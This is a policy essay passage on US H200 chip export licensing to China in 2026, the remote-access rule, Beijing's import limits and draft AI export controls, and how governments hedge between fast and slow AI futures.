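Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse a licence. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised remote users from using the chips.

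The exporter must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. If Nvidia sold as many H200s as the cap allowed, China would get a third of the two countries' combined supply. Its share of all new computing power would be much smaller, since American customers also buy newer chips that China can't. The policy allows a sale that an adoption-first strategist wanted, with the cap and the ban on delaying American orders that a supporter of domestic diffusion would ask for.

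The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, which enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) set out the tariff, which applies to certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Some commentators still regard it as an illegal licence fee, according to Brookings.

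Deliveries began only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was thought to have an American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The American rule allowed case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau, and still presumed refusal for Chinese companies elsewhere. Hong Kong was one of the few places that met both conditions, because it is outside the mainland but counts as China under American export rules.

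By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, and the tariff would raise at most about $600 million. These sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have recorded all of the stockpiled chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of the stockpile may be wrong.

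Nvidia then stopped the shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. By then the policy had neither flooded China with American chips nor won back much of the market for Nvidia.

### The rule on remote access

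While Washington was licensing chips for China, it was also preparing to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres. That is enough for a lot of ordinary business use but far too little to train a frontier model quickly.

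A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule could end up close to a ban or fairly permissive. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator will have to know what its customer is using them for. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

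When BIS announced the rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual authorship suggests that American agencies didn't all share the same strategy.

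### China's limits on imports and exports

Beijing had its own reasons to limit H200 imports. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

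This gives Chinese laboratories some of the best chips they can legally get for frontier research, while Huawei and its competitors keep a protected market for chips that run models. The approach is expensive. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in all of 2026. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, three times its price a year earlier.

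Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's reluctance as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI, because a country that was would not refuse the better chip. They wrote on 1 July, before the reports that companies could buy H200s for training. Beijing now looks more like a government that wants to reach the frontier without depending on Nvidia than one that is ignoring it. Chinese companies also want far more American hardware than Beijing seems comfortable with. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

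In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

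The draft would let foreign users keep using Chinese online services, whereas the American order of June 2026 cut foreign users off. But a ministry in another country that wants a Chinese company to install its best model in a local data centre might have to wait for Beijing's approval.

### Hedging or contradiction

Both governments are following more than one view at once. This can be a sensible hedge if each policy would help in a different future and neither undermines the other. Selling chips to allies while denying them to China meets both conditions. The sales build market share, which is useful if progress is slow, and the restrictions on China protect the lead if progress is fast. The sales don't undermine the restrictions much, because a data centre in Japan does little to help Beijing as long as Chinese companies can't rent it.

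The H200 licences and the remote-access rule are less consistent with each other, since they concern the same Chinese companies and many of the same chips. An operator in Malaysia can stop renting chips to ByteDance as soon as the US government objects, but the government cannot switch off chips that ByteDance owns in Shanghai. The United States therefore allowed direct sales, which it controls less, while restricting offshore renting, which it controls more. Supporters could answer that direct sales came with a cap, tests and a payment, while offshore renting had grown without limit. That is a good argument for limiting the renting but a weak one for allowing the sales. The contradiction mattered less in practice because Beijing refused most of the chips.

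Spreading American chips can also conflict with spreading American models, since American data centres abroad serve Chinese models too. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick welcome the remote-access rule because it could help American laboratories widen their lead, but the rule won't stop those data centres from serving Chinese models. People who want American chips everywhere can accept this, but those who want American models everywhere can't, unless those models win on price and quality.

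The Exports Program and the June order conflict more directly. Through the programme, Washington asks foreign governments to rely on American AI for years, while the order showed that their access could end in an afternoon. If models are becoming dangerous, Washington may sometimes need the power to cut off access. It could reduce the damage by publishing in advance which capabilities would trigger a cutoff, who would be exempt, and how customers could appeal.

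China's combination of open models and draft controls is closer to a hedge. Beijing can keep giving away models that are already public while reserving the right to withhold a better one later. If foreign developers start to expect Beijing to withhold models, it will lose some goodwill, but those developers will keep the copies they have.

### Policies for several futures

A few measures make sense under almost any forecast. Securing model weights is useful if progress is slow, because a model stays valuable for longer, and also if progress is fast, because a model would be decisive. It is less useful if rivals can copy models by distillation, though it still slows them down. Ding's history suggests that training people and reorganising public agencies to use AI would bring benefits slowly. In a fast takeoff this work would be urgent, because a better model would be little help to an army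 that could not install it. Those who put adoption first also lose very little by stopping chip smuggling, since a smuggled chip gives America no influence over its buyer.

Other choices are hard to reverse. A government cannot recall exported chips or open weights, although the chips lose most of their value within several years. It can refuse a sale now and approve it next year, but by then the customer may have built its software around Huawei's chips. After a cutoff, restoring a customer's trust may take longer than restoring service.

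Renting out computing power keeps more options open than selling chips. Suppose officials think the fast world, in which copying is hard, has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that exporting would then do nine times as much harm as the good it does otherwise. By the break-even rule, they should allow exports only if the chance is below 10 percent. Over the five years that a chip stays useful, the chance is 23 percent, so they should not allow the sale. Over a one-year rental it is only 5 percent, so they could allow the rental and decide again the next year. This assumes that officials would recognise the fast world in time and refuse to renew. It also ignores that the customer would keep whatever it trained during the year.

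Importing countries have good reason to want the reverse, because the arrangement that is easiest for Washington to undo leaves a buyer in Jakarta or Brasília most exposed. A careful government will therefore prefer to own chips, hold copies of open models, and rent only what it could do without. Importing countries gain from competition between American and Chinese suppliers, and would lose if both hoarded their best systems. They also care about things that neither exporter's strategy is designed to provide, such as good performance in local languages, work for local companies, and a say in where their data goes. The American-owned data centres that the remote-access rule favours may well be better run than local ones, but an American company will decide who gets to use them.
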